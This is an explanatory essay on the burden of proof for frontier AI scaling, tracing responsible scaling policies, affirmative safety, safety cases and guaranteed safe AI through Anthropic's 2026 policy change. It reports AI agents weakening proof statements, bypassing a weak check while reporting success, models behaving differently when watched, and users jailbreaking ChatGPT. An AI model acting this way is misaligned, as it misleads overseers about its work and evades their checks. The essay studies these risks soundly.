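# Should AI developers have to prove safety before scaling, or act only on evidence of danger?

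## 2023: two proposals for what developers must show

Scaling means training AI models with more computing power and data than earlier models to make them more capable. It has produced today's frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers cannot fully predict which abilities a larger model will have, and some could do great harm. Since 2023, researchers, companies and legislators have argued over what a developer should have to show before it trains or releases the next model.

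One view is that the developer must show that the risk is acceptably low before proceeding. *Affirmative safety* (2024) later gave this rule its name. The other view is that the developer may continue until tests reveal a dangerous capability, and must then adopt stricter safeguards or pause until it has them. The dispute is over who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden, so a jury with reasonable doubts acquits.

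For AI, much of the evidence comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it. To test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, testers can question it about laboratory protocols, or give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets.

| What the tests find | Developer must first show safety | Safeguards follow evidence of danger |
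| --- | --- | --- |
| The model takes novices much closer to a weapon | Stop until safeguards are adequate | Stop until safeguards are adequate |
| The model gives no real help, and the testers have good reason to trust that result | Continue | Continue |
| Results are mixed, or the testers doubt that they saw the model's full ability | Stop | Continue |

Inconclusive results are common. A model may do badly on a test because it lacks the knowledge, because the testers asked in the wrong way, or because its training to refuse harmful requests kept the knowledge out of its answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, conceded in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

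### Proof before release

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for the stricter rule before a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the same subcommittee for licensing two months earlier. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) pointed to nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches, where providers must show that a product meets stated safety criteria before anyone may sell it. Food safety experts had told him that sandwiches face far more regulations than AI. He would apply the same requirement to AI even if providers could not meet it ("If that's not possible, so be it").

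Russell acknowledged a weakness in the comparison. Nuclear regulators have standard reactor designs with reasonably well-understood safety properties. In 2023, nobody could write a criterion that would rule out only the AI systems that threaten human survival, and there was no accepted safe design for a law to prescribe. Russell instead proposed basic requirements, including a ban on behaviours such as copying themselves, breaking into other computers and defaming real people. A system that did any of these would be taken off the market immediately, and its provider might be fined. Russell called the requirements necessary but not sufficient, since a system could meet all of them and still do harm. He also expected them to push developers to research how to make their systems predictable.

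Withdrawing a product after it misbehaves is still a response to evidence of danger. Later versions of the idea asked developers to demonstrate safety earlier. In March 2024, a group of Western and Chinese scientists that included Russell met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and named red lines that no AI system should cross, such as replicating itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. They said developers should have to demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross these lines, through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. In Venice that September, the IDAIS scientists asked that developers make a high-confidence safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) before deploying a model whose capabilities exceed set thresholds.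 The Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by more than 200 prominent people in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such prohibitions, with means of enforcing them, by the end of 2026.

With red lines, a regulator doesn't have to define safety in general. A government can easily write a rule that no model may give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, but it is much harder for a developer to show in advance that a model never will, whatever anyone types.

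Akash Wasil asked for this before Russell did, in *Reframing the burden of proof* (April 2023). He thought people who work on evaluations tended to assume a model was safe if testers found no danger, and he gave three reasons for reversing that assumption. Human extinction would be a far greater loss than a delay of some years in getting safe AI. Tests might never catch every danger, especially in a model with an incentive to hide what it can do. And outside auditors have less money, expertise and access than the companies they check, which is why the US Food and Drug Administration makes drug companies run the trials. Readers of the post questioned the word "proof", since in practice a company would more likely offer a report that it had searched hard and found no problems. They also worried that strict rules might hold back a responsible developer and let a careless one overtake it.

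Others in the 2023 forum debates objected that applying the same burden to every earlier technology would have stifled a great deal of innovation. One answer was that critics must first show that AI could be dangerous in principle, and each manufacturer must then show that its own system is safe. Those who gave this answer thought critics had already met their part of the burden. That answer supports something like drug approval better than it supports a general pause.

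In August 2023, three American advocacy groups, the AI Now Institute, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, published *Zero Trust AI Governance*. Their proposal would require companies to prove at every stage of a system's life that it is not harmful. The groups also wanted bright-line prohibitions and immediate enforcement of existing laws, because they did not trust companies to regulate themselves.

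### Safeguards that follow capability

The other proposal took practical form on 19 September 2023, when Anthropic published its policy with advice from ARC Evals, a non-profit, now called METR, that tests models for dangerous capabilities. A week later the non-profit published the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The paper asks a developer to write down which test results would make further scaling unsafe, what protections it needs, how it will catch early warning signs, whether it will pause if its protections fall behind, and how outsiders can check that it is following the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped promote the idea, called this pattern an if-then commitment in a 2024 paper.

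METR considered a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work for a biological weapon. Its developer would need to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help. It would also need security good enough to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could get round the restrictions. If the developer can't reliably restrict use, it should not deploy the model, even internally. Until its security is good enough, it should protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such capabilities. For much stronger capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought that adequate protection might need scientific advances whose timing can't be predicted, and that an RSP might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

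Anthropic turned this into a set of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling pathogens. It defined catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a set of tasks that test for early signs of autonomous self-replication. Anthropic judged a model by what it could do after further tuning costing up to 1 percent of its training budget. Training a model to refuse requests therefore did not count in its favour, because a thief could undo that training.

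Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as raw computing power. It aimed to set the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would gain the abilities, to allow for overshooting between tests. If a test triggered before the security for the next level was ready, Anthropic would pause training while staff checked whether the alarm was false. Before releasing a model, it also had to have world-class experts spend dozens of hours on each area of risk trying, and failing, to extract dangerous help with all safeguards switched on.

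Anthropic therefore committed to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements in time. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government that autumn, called this perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in 2026.

The evidence of danger from Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, was inconclusive. Anthropic judged that the model sometimes produced information about catastrophic misuse that was hard to find elsewhere, but too unreliably to raise the danger much. Under Anthropic's policy, this was a reason to keep testing, and the company could keep scaling meanwhile. Russell's rule would have required affirmative evidence of safety, which Anthropic described as "generally not possible today". Applied strictly, that rule would probably have stopped every leading developer in 2023.

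The early-warning margin shifts some of the burden of proof onto the company. A result close to the threshold halts training until Anthropic shows that the alarm was false. Some defenders of RSPs went further and argued that making a company check whether its model could be dangerous already puts the burden of proof on it. That holds as long as the tests can detect dangerous abilities, but if a test misses one altogether, training continues.

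### The argument on LessWrong

Much of the argument over these documents took place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites popular with AI safety researchers, in the weeks before Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Most participants thought AI might kill everyone, but they disagreed about what to ask for.

Karnofsky supported RSPs, but in *We're Not Ready* (2023) he wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. He put the chance of misaligned AI running the world at between 10 and 90 percent if AI capable of this came soon and on the current path. He disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, who is Anthropic's president. He feared that campaigning for a pause would lead to one that left out some countries, or that banned large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving. He thought an agreement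 to stop *if* certain dangers appeared was worth having, because even people who considered the risks remote could accept it. Commenters answered that surveys already showed considerable public support for a pause. Others doubted that this support would survive the job losses and stock market falls that a halt to chip production would bring.

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should press for that condition in an RSP. Hubinger thought that calling for a pause without one gave governments no guidance on what to do. A commenter on the post was content to pause first and negotiate the conditions afterwards. When told that substantial risk from the next generation of models would be very surprising,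 the commenter shared the intuition but did not trust anyone's intuition, including their own, enough to put the risk of extinction below 1 percent for each tenfold increase in computing power. A 1 percent risk of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Several generations of models have since come out without such a disaster, but this would be the most likely outcome even if the risk had been 1 percent.

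Simeon Campos, founder of the French non-profit SaferAI, criticized Anthropic's policy for departing from standard risk management. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Campos (2023) observed that risk management normally begins by setting how likely a harm of a given size may be, then estimates whether the project stays within that limit. US nuclear regulators, for example, require a reactor design to keep damage to the core below one event in 10,000 years. Anthropic's policy set no such limit, and it called some dangers "unlikely" without giving a number. Campos argued that developers who don't know how large a risk is have failed to show safety. He wanted experts to estimate, for instance, the yearly chance that Russia or China would steal an ASL-3 model, and the chance that someone would then use it to build a biological weapon.

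Karnofsky's case for RSPs partly answers this by arguing that good rules are very hard to design, so it is better to let companies try a first version and improve it. Campos had asked for an example of any industry whose safety framework had improved substantially within a few years; in aviation, it took decades of crashes. He also had a precedent for estimating poorly understood risks, since nuclear engineers began calculating accident probabilities in the 1970s, when they knew little about the rare, severe accidents. It is still unclear whether a number based on expert guesses would constrain a company more than a test with a fixed trigger. The company could adjust the guesses to suit itself, but a trigger that isn't based on a risk tolerance doesn't show how much risk the company is accepting.

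Campos also objected to METR's exception for rivals, which would let a developer keep scaling if less careful competitors were racing ahead and it had exhausted other ways to stop them. Campos thought this made the commitment meaningless. As a safeguard, METR would require the developer to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

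Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wanted companies to state directly when they would stop. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), a dialogue with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he proposed the name "Conditional Pause Commitments", because "responsible scaling" presumes that scaling can be responsible. He saw the core of Anthropic's policy as an IOU, since the company had put off defining the fourth level, where models might begin to escape human control. Elsewhere he argued that the ASL-3 security measures would never stop Anthropic, because they were a checklist it could complete whenever it chose. Hubinger replied that Anthropic had promised to wait if the model was ready before the security measures were. A critic of METR's proposal asked for a clear threshold that would almost completely stop AI development and that no company could game.

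Greenblatt agreed about the name and put the chance that Anthropic would fulfill the IOU within two years at roughly 60 percent, if no model reached ASL-3 first. He was more hopeful than Habryka about tests for danger, and thought evaluators could tell when the risk of existential catastrophe from further scaling began to exceed 1 percent, though 0.1 percent would be harder. But he thought it quite unlikely that within five years anyone could build a good affirmative safety case from an understanding of a model's inner workings. He said that demanding one would come close to a ban, a consequence Russell had already accepted.

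Hubinger's own plan leads to a similar requirement. He thought researchers could already reliably test what a model *could* do, but not what it *would* try to do. For the near term, he proposed a capability trigger. Once models might be able to seize power, he wanted scaling blocked until developers understood them well enough to show that they were safe. Another commenter doubted that the switch to requiring proof would come in time, because the tests would fail at some point and nobody would know in advance when.

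Many critics feared that governments would accept company policies in place of law. METR edited its post on 26 October to stress that RSPs were no substitute for regulation. Paul Christiano, who had done much of the original design of RSPs, made the same point in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). Wasil remained suspicious of companies asking to keep scaling under a catchy name.

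The two sides have since moved closer on whether companies would pause on their own. Greenblatt wrote that he wished he had said in the dialogue that they probably would not. Karnofsky denied in an interview that RSPs were meant as a promise to pause whatever competitors did. Anthropic's 2023 text does not fit that account well. Its pause commitment did not depend on what rivals did, except in extreme emergencies, and a footnote ruled out using other companies' dangerous models to excuse its own.

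Some groups wanted limits imposed without waiting for test results. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reviewed the companies' policies in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* (2023). He rated Anthropic's and OpenAI's the best but still wanted governments to cap computing power, monitor chips and halt advances in chipmaking. MIRI now calls for an international agreement to stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In 2025 its researchers drafted one that would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation. ControlAI, a London campaign group, lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence. PauseAI, a grassroots campaign, wants a treaty to halt training of the most powerful general models until developers know how to build them safely and the public has democratic control over them.

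## 2024: both proposals in detail, and whether safety can be shown

Wasil and Campos set out the stricter rule in detail in *Affirmative safety*, which they wrote with Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and two others. A regulator would set a limit on the chance of each kind of harm, and a developer would have to show that its activities stayed under every limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for AI escaping human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for.

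The precedent, which Campos had cited in 2023, is the US nuclear limit of one damaged core per reactor in 10,000 years. At that limit, a hundred reactors would have about one damaged core per century. The table for AI gives no time period, so nobody can do the same calculation with it. If 1 in 100,000 were a daily limit, it would allow a risk of about 1 in 270 per year. If it covered the lifetime of one model, the yearly risk would depend on how many models companies released. A regulator would have to specify the time period before any developer could comply.

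The paper sorts the technical evidence into three kinds. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice helps train a model, and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or only learned to give answers the novice would believe. Cognitive evidence comes from inside the model. Testers could train 100 models, some of which follow instructions only when they infer that someone is watching. They would then ask the developer to identify those models using inputs on which all 100 behave alike. Wasil and his coauthors conceded that research on model internals had not yet produced anything that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Developmental evidence concerns how the developer built the system, and would ideally include a mathematical guarantee about the training method. The regulator would also look at company practices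 such as security, emergency plans and safety culture, which the International Atomic Energy Agency already assesses at nuclear plants by interviewing staff and watching them work.

### What testing can establish

If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 474,000 trials in total.

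Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is a little generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without one, and 95 percent confidence would require three million miles without a failure. They add that the result holds only while conditions stay the same. If other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars, the million miles no longer prove much about the car's safety.

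A developer can easily run 300,000 automated prompts through a chatbot. But the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and an attacker doesn't pick prompts at random. If each attempt to get round the safeguards had a 1 in 5,000 chance of working, someone who made 500 independent attempts would have nearly a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that users found ways round ChatGPT's restrictions within a day of its release, even though testers had examined it for months.

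A developer can't run the trials for a catastrophe, because that would mean releasing a model into 300,000 separate worlds and counting the epidemics. Instead, the developer has to break the path to disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each. The numbers below are invented to show how such an estimate works.

| Step | Invented estimate |
| --- | --- |
| People per year who try to use the model to make a biological weapon | 10 |
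| Chance that one of them gets past the safeguards | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that the model's help then produces a working weapon | 1 in 20 |
| Chance that the weapon causes a catastrophe | 1 in 10 |

Multiplying the four estimates gives a risk of about 1 in 2,000 per year. That is fifty times the limit in the illustrative table, if that limit is yearly. To comply, the developer would need safeguards that let through only 1 person in 5,000. But if each estimate is three times too low, the true risk is about 1 in 25, and if each is three times too high, it is about 1 in 160,000, which is within the limit. Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, can improve the second estimate, and laboratory studies can improve the third, but the first depends on intelligence about terrorists.

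Multiplying also assumes that the steps are independent. Two filters that each miss 1 dangerous request in 1,000 would together miss 1 in a million, but only if the requests that get past one are no more likely to get past the other. That is doubtful for two filters trained on similar data.

### Safety cases

A safety case sets out such a chain of reasoning so that others can challenge it. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the method in 1965, and other industries later adopted it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues adapted it to advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, made it a research programme. The simplest kind of safety case is an inability argument, which is the argument that a model could not cause the harm even without safeguards.

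In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues from the institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI worked out a safety case for cyberattacks. They start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then pick the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't manage those is unlikely to manage anything worse. In one scenario, a person with no technical expertise uses the model to attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a "cybersecurity apprentice". Testers can't let anyone try this, so they use exercises in which the model must find and exploit a planted weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters. They compare the model's scores with those of people at different skill levels who can use only internet search.

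The developer must then argue that the testers saw the model's best performance: that they gave it tools, tuned it on relevant examples and kept going until more effort brought little improvement. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are ways the argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose exercises that the model does badly on. A hostile state might tune the model on a secret collection of software flaws and get better performance from it than the testers did. For new kinds of attack that nobody has thought to test, the case relies on monitoring after release and a plan to take the model offline. The defeater here is that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Some steps in the argument have no evidence behind them, including the assumption that the template covers every way tests could understate a model's ability.

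Goemans and colleagues set no numerical limit, because doing so would have implied more rigour than anyone could yet deliver. They also thought a complete case, covering every risk over a model's whole life, was not feasible in 2024. So the most detailed early attempt at a safety case did not try to show that a risk was below a stated probability, which is what *Affirmative safety* asks for.

An inability argument also stops working as models improve. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software, so the makers of leading models can hardly argue that their models are incapable of cyberattacks. They must argue instead that their safeguards hold, or that the model would behave well even where it could do harm. Safety arguments about other risks still rely heavily on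 limited ability. In October 2026, it was METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was low.

Safety engineers have criticized AI researchers for borrowing the name of the method without most of its practice. One such criticism is *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, a centre of safety engineering. In their field, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and test flights without a crash are only one part of the evidence. AI researchers mostly start a safety case once the model exists, and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn that this can turn into "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision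 already made. Greenblatt had a similar worry and thought developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

The York proposal is to start earlier, for example by changing the training data to limit what a model learns about weapons, and to record why each choice reduces a hazard. That would make for a better argument, but a general-purpose model still wouldn't be limited to a particular context of use, which is less of a problem for aircraft makers. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers traditionally judge a system in its context of use, such as certain roads and speed limits for a self-driving car.

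Requiring proof before *scaling* has a further problem, because much of the evidence comes from tests on a finished model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) supports a strict affirmative standard for a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. It also accepts that a conclusive safety case for a very advanced model may be impossible before training. It proposes that the technical teams make a new case to the project's board at each of several set thresholds. The evidence for each step would come largely from the previous model, which helps only if the next model is not too different.

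### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers hoped to replace much of this judgement with mathematics. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that provable safety was the only path to controllable AGI. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling drugs without them is. Both co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI with Dalrymple, Russell and others. It puts the burden of proof on developers when their systems exceed some level of risk or capability.

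Their design has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what would happen if the AI took a given action. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper bound on the chance that it won't. In an electrical grid, for instance, the world model would cover the power lines and the range of possible demand, and the specification might be that no line carries more than its safe load. The AI would propose how to route the power, and its plan would take effect only if the verifier proved that every line would stay within its safe load.

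The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that minimum is 90 percent over 1,000 steps and 37 percent over 10,000.

Critics think that nobody can build good enough world models for the dangers that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson used the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land safely. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Dickson also considered a machine that would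 provably never make harmful DNA. He argued that knowing whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic said that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

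Nora Ammann, a coauthor of the 2024 paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be vague as long as it errs on the side of caution. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would still take a great deal of biology, though far less than simulating a body. While the system is running, a monitor could compare the world with the model and hand control to a simpler backup if the two diverged.

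The 2024 paper argues more boldly that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This doesn't quite follow, because such an AI needs to predict only the effects of its own plan, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every action it allows.

Ammann conceded that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She thought it better suited to grids, supply chains and secure software. But the frontier models that companies want to scale are general systems that people direct in ordinary language. Guaranteed safe AI doesn't give a company a way to prove that its next chatbot is safe to release, though it could let people use a powerful model for narrow tasks while keeping it contained.

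### What cheap proofs have changed

In 2024, writing proofs about software was slow work for experts. AI now does much of it. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. A separate program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

The hard part now is deciding what to prove. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this work took its definition of correct behaviour from existing test programs, which were never meant as specifications. A library can be called "verified" even when the theorem covers only one sequence of calls to it. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), AI agents fixed 85 percent of a set of real software problems unaided. Writing their own formal specifications first did not help them, but when the researchers supplied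 correct ones, they fixed between 94 and 96 percent.

AI agents can also game the process. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that agents tend to weaken the statement they are supposed to prove if that lets the proof succeed, and recommends that human experts keep control of the specification. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software in which an encoder passed its proofs even though it was correct for only one set of parameters. In another case, an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

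Dickson had expected roughly this in 2024, when he granted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help much with modelling the world or specifying harm. None of these new proofs is about how a frontier model behaves. It is hard to write down what a software library should do, and much harder to write down what counts as helping a terrorist, in any language and over any number of innocent-looking questions. A buyer would also need to know that the system in use is the one the proof covers. Ammann proposed cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware for this.

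### Karnofsky's case for if-then commitments

Karnofsky (2024) wanted something companies could start on before anyone knew how to show that a frontier model was safe. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* works through one commitment. Its trigger, or tripwire, is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky pictures someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The safeguards against misuse and theft resemble those in METR's example, but a developer that can't provide both should not even keep the model.

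The ideal test would give such people a laboratory and the model and see whether they succeed, but that is obviously out of the question. Karnofsky suggested substitutes, such as having volunteers work with a harmless pathogen, or having a human expert play the part of a future AI over a chat service to learn where advice helps most. The cheapest test is a set of questions easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them probably can't advise a weapon-maker, provided the testers drew out its full ability. A good score is much weaker evidence that it can, which is why Karnofsky, like Anthropic, allowed for an early-warning margin.

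This approach is attractive because what it requires of a developer depends on the danger. If the capability is decades away, the developer has to do little beyond running the tests. If it is close, the developer knows from the commitment which safeguards it needs and roughly by when. A strict burden of proof imposes all its requirements at once, whether or not the danger is real.

Karnofsky's second argument, in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024), was that companies should start with rough policies and improve them as they learned, as they do with their products. He observed that nuclear regulators estimate the risk of one kind of accident, and drug regulators measure a drug's effects on set indicators of health. For AI-assisted weapons, there were no past incidents to count and no dangerous models to study. Solid numbers might be unavailable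 until such models existed, when the risk could already be significant, and mature risk management could take decades. He asked critics to look less at a policy's rigour and more at how often the company revised it and whether the company resolved the questions it had left open.

This is a reasonable way to improve a test, but a poor way to discover that a safeguard against catastrophe doesn't work. Karnofsky acknowledged that testers would probably never be able to rule out completely that a model had a tripwire capability, and that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. In the long run, he wanted governments to regulate developers more strictly than they would regulate themselves.

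Karnofsky accepted an escape clause like METR's, which a company could use if a rival without such commitments came close to building a more capable model. He hoped this was not imminent, because a few companies interested in such commitments would probably build the next generation of the most capable models. But rivals are likely to be close together when models become dangerous, so the clause could release a company from its commitments in the situation they were meant for. His answer was to build wider agreement and stronger enforcement over time.

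*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines that companies had committed in 2020 to pause development if an AI appeared to behave deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. The post argues that companies should honour the commitments they would have made then, and pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed.

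People in 2020 might have chosen bad thresholds. A model that deceives someone in a contrived test may be far from able to cause a disaster, and Karnofsky himself expected many early tests to look ill-conceived within a year or two. But a company can call any threshold bad when its next model is about to cross it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell an honest correction from an excuse unless the company said beforehand what evidence would justify a change.

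## 2024 to 2026: what companies did as models neared the thresholds

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union endorsed the idea of thresholds in a separate statement. The companies set their own thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had crossed them. The commitments did not specify what a company should do if it couldn't tell whether it had crossed a threshold.

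The resulting frameworks differ in what they require at a threshold. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. An internal group reviews a report on the safeguards, though OpenAI does not call it a safety case. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires review of a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a "critical capability level". If the model could greatly speed up AI research, the requirement also covers large-scale use inside the company. Meta's framework of February 2025 did not require a safety case, but staff had to stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and they could not reduce the risk. At all three companies,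 the company's own leaders make the final decision.

### Anthropic and the biological threshold

Anthropic has published the most about what happened when its models neared a threshold. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had left out basic ways of getting better answers from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. It also could not reliably predict the early-warning margin it had promised in 2023. It began relying on rough predictions and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic thought these lapses had posed minimal risk, but an early-warning margin gives little protection if its size is unknown.

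In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. It could no longer argue well that the risk of the model helping someone make a biological weapon was low, though it had not found that the model could do so. Anthropic later explained that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could not make a strong case that they were safe. The tests were also too limited to provide strong evidence of danger.

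Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence. Nine months after the activation, it still described the results as ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models come out before they end. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a trial that illustrates how inconclusive even a careful study can be. It gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble recreating a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models and half could use only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so AI might have lowered the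 novices' chances somewhat or more than doubled them.

The main ASL-3 safeguard against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its policy, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy. The classifiers annoyed some customers by blocking harmless requests, and they needed work from many teams that had other priorities. Karnofsky was unsure whether the result justified the effort.

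He thought the results on security were mixed. Staff read the ASL-3 security standard in two ways, one achievable but not very ambitious, and the other too ambitious to reach. Much of the work went into a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's network, which make a model's weights harder to copy. In the month of the activation, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders.

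Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its new ASL-3 safeguards, a middle course between the two rules in this dispute. A strict burden of proof would have kept the model off the market, while a rule that waited for evidence of danger would have allowed its release with the old safeguards. OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High biological capability although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This approach is sensible when the next set of safeguards is ready and affordable, but Anthropic did not expect that to be true of the set after ASL-3.

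### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also required a limited form of affirmative safety. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

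On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. It said that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old policy and dropped the researcher threshold, the duty to write an affirmative case and the commitment to pause.

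Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, so reaching one did not give it a convincing case to take to governments and rivals. Second, US federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, with little progress on safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for more capable models. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND's conclusion that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

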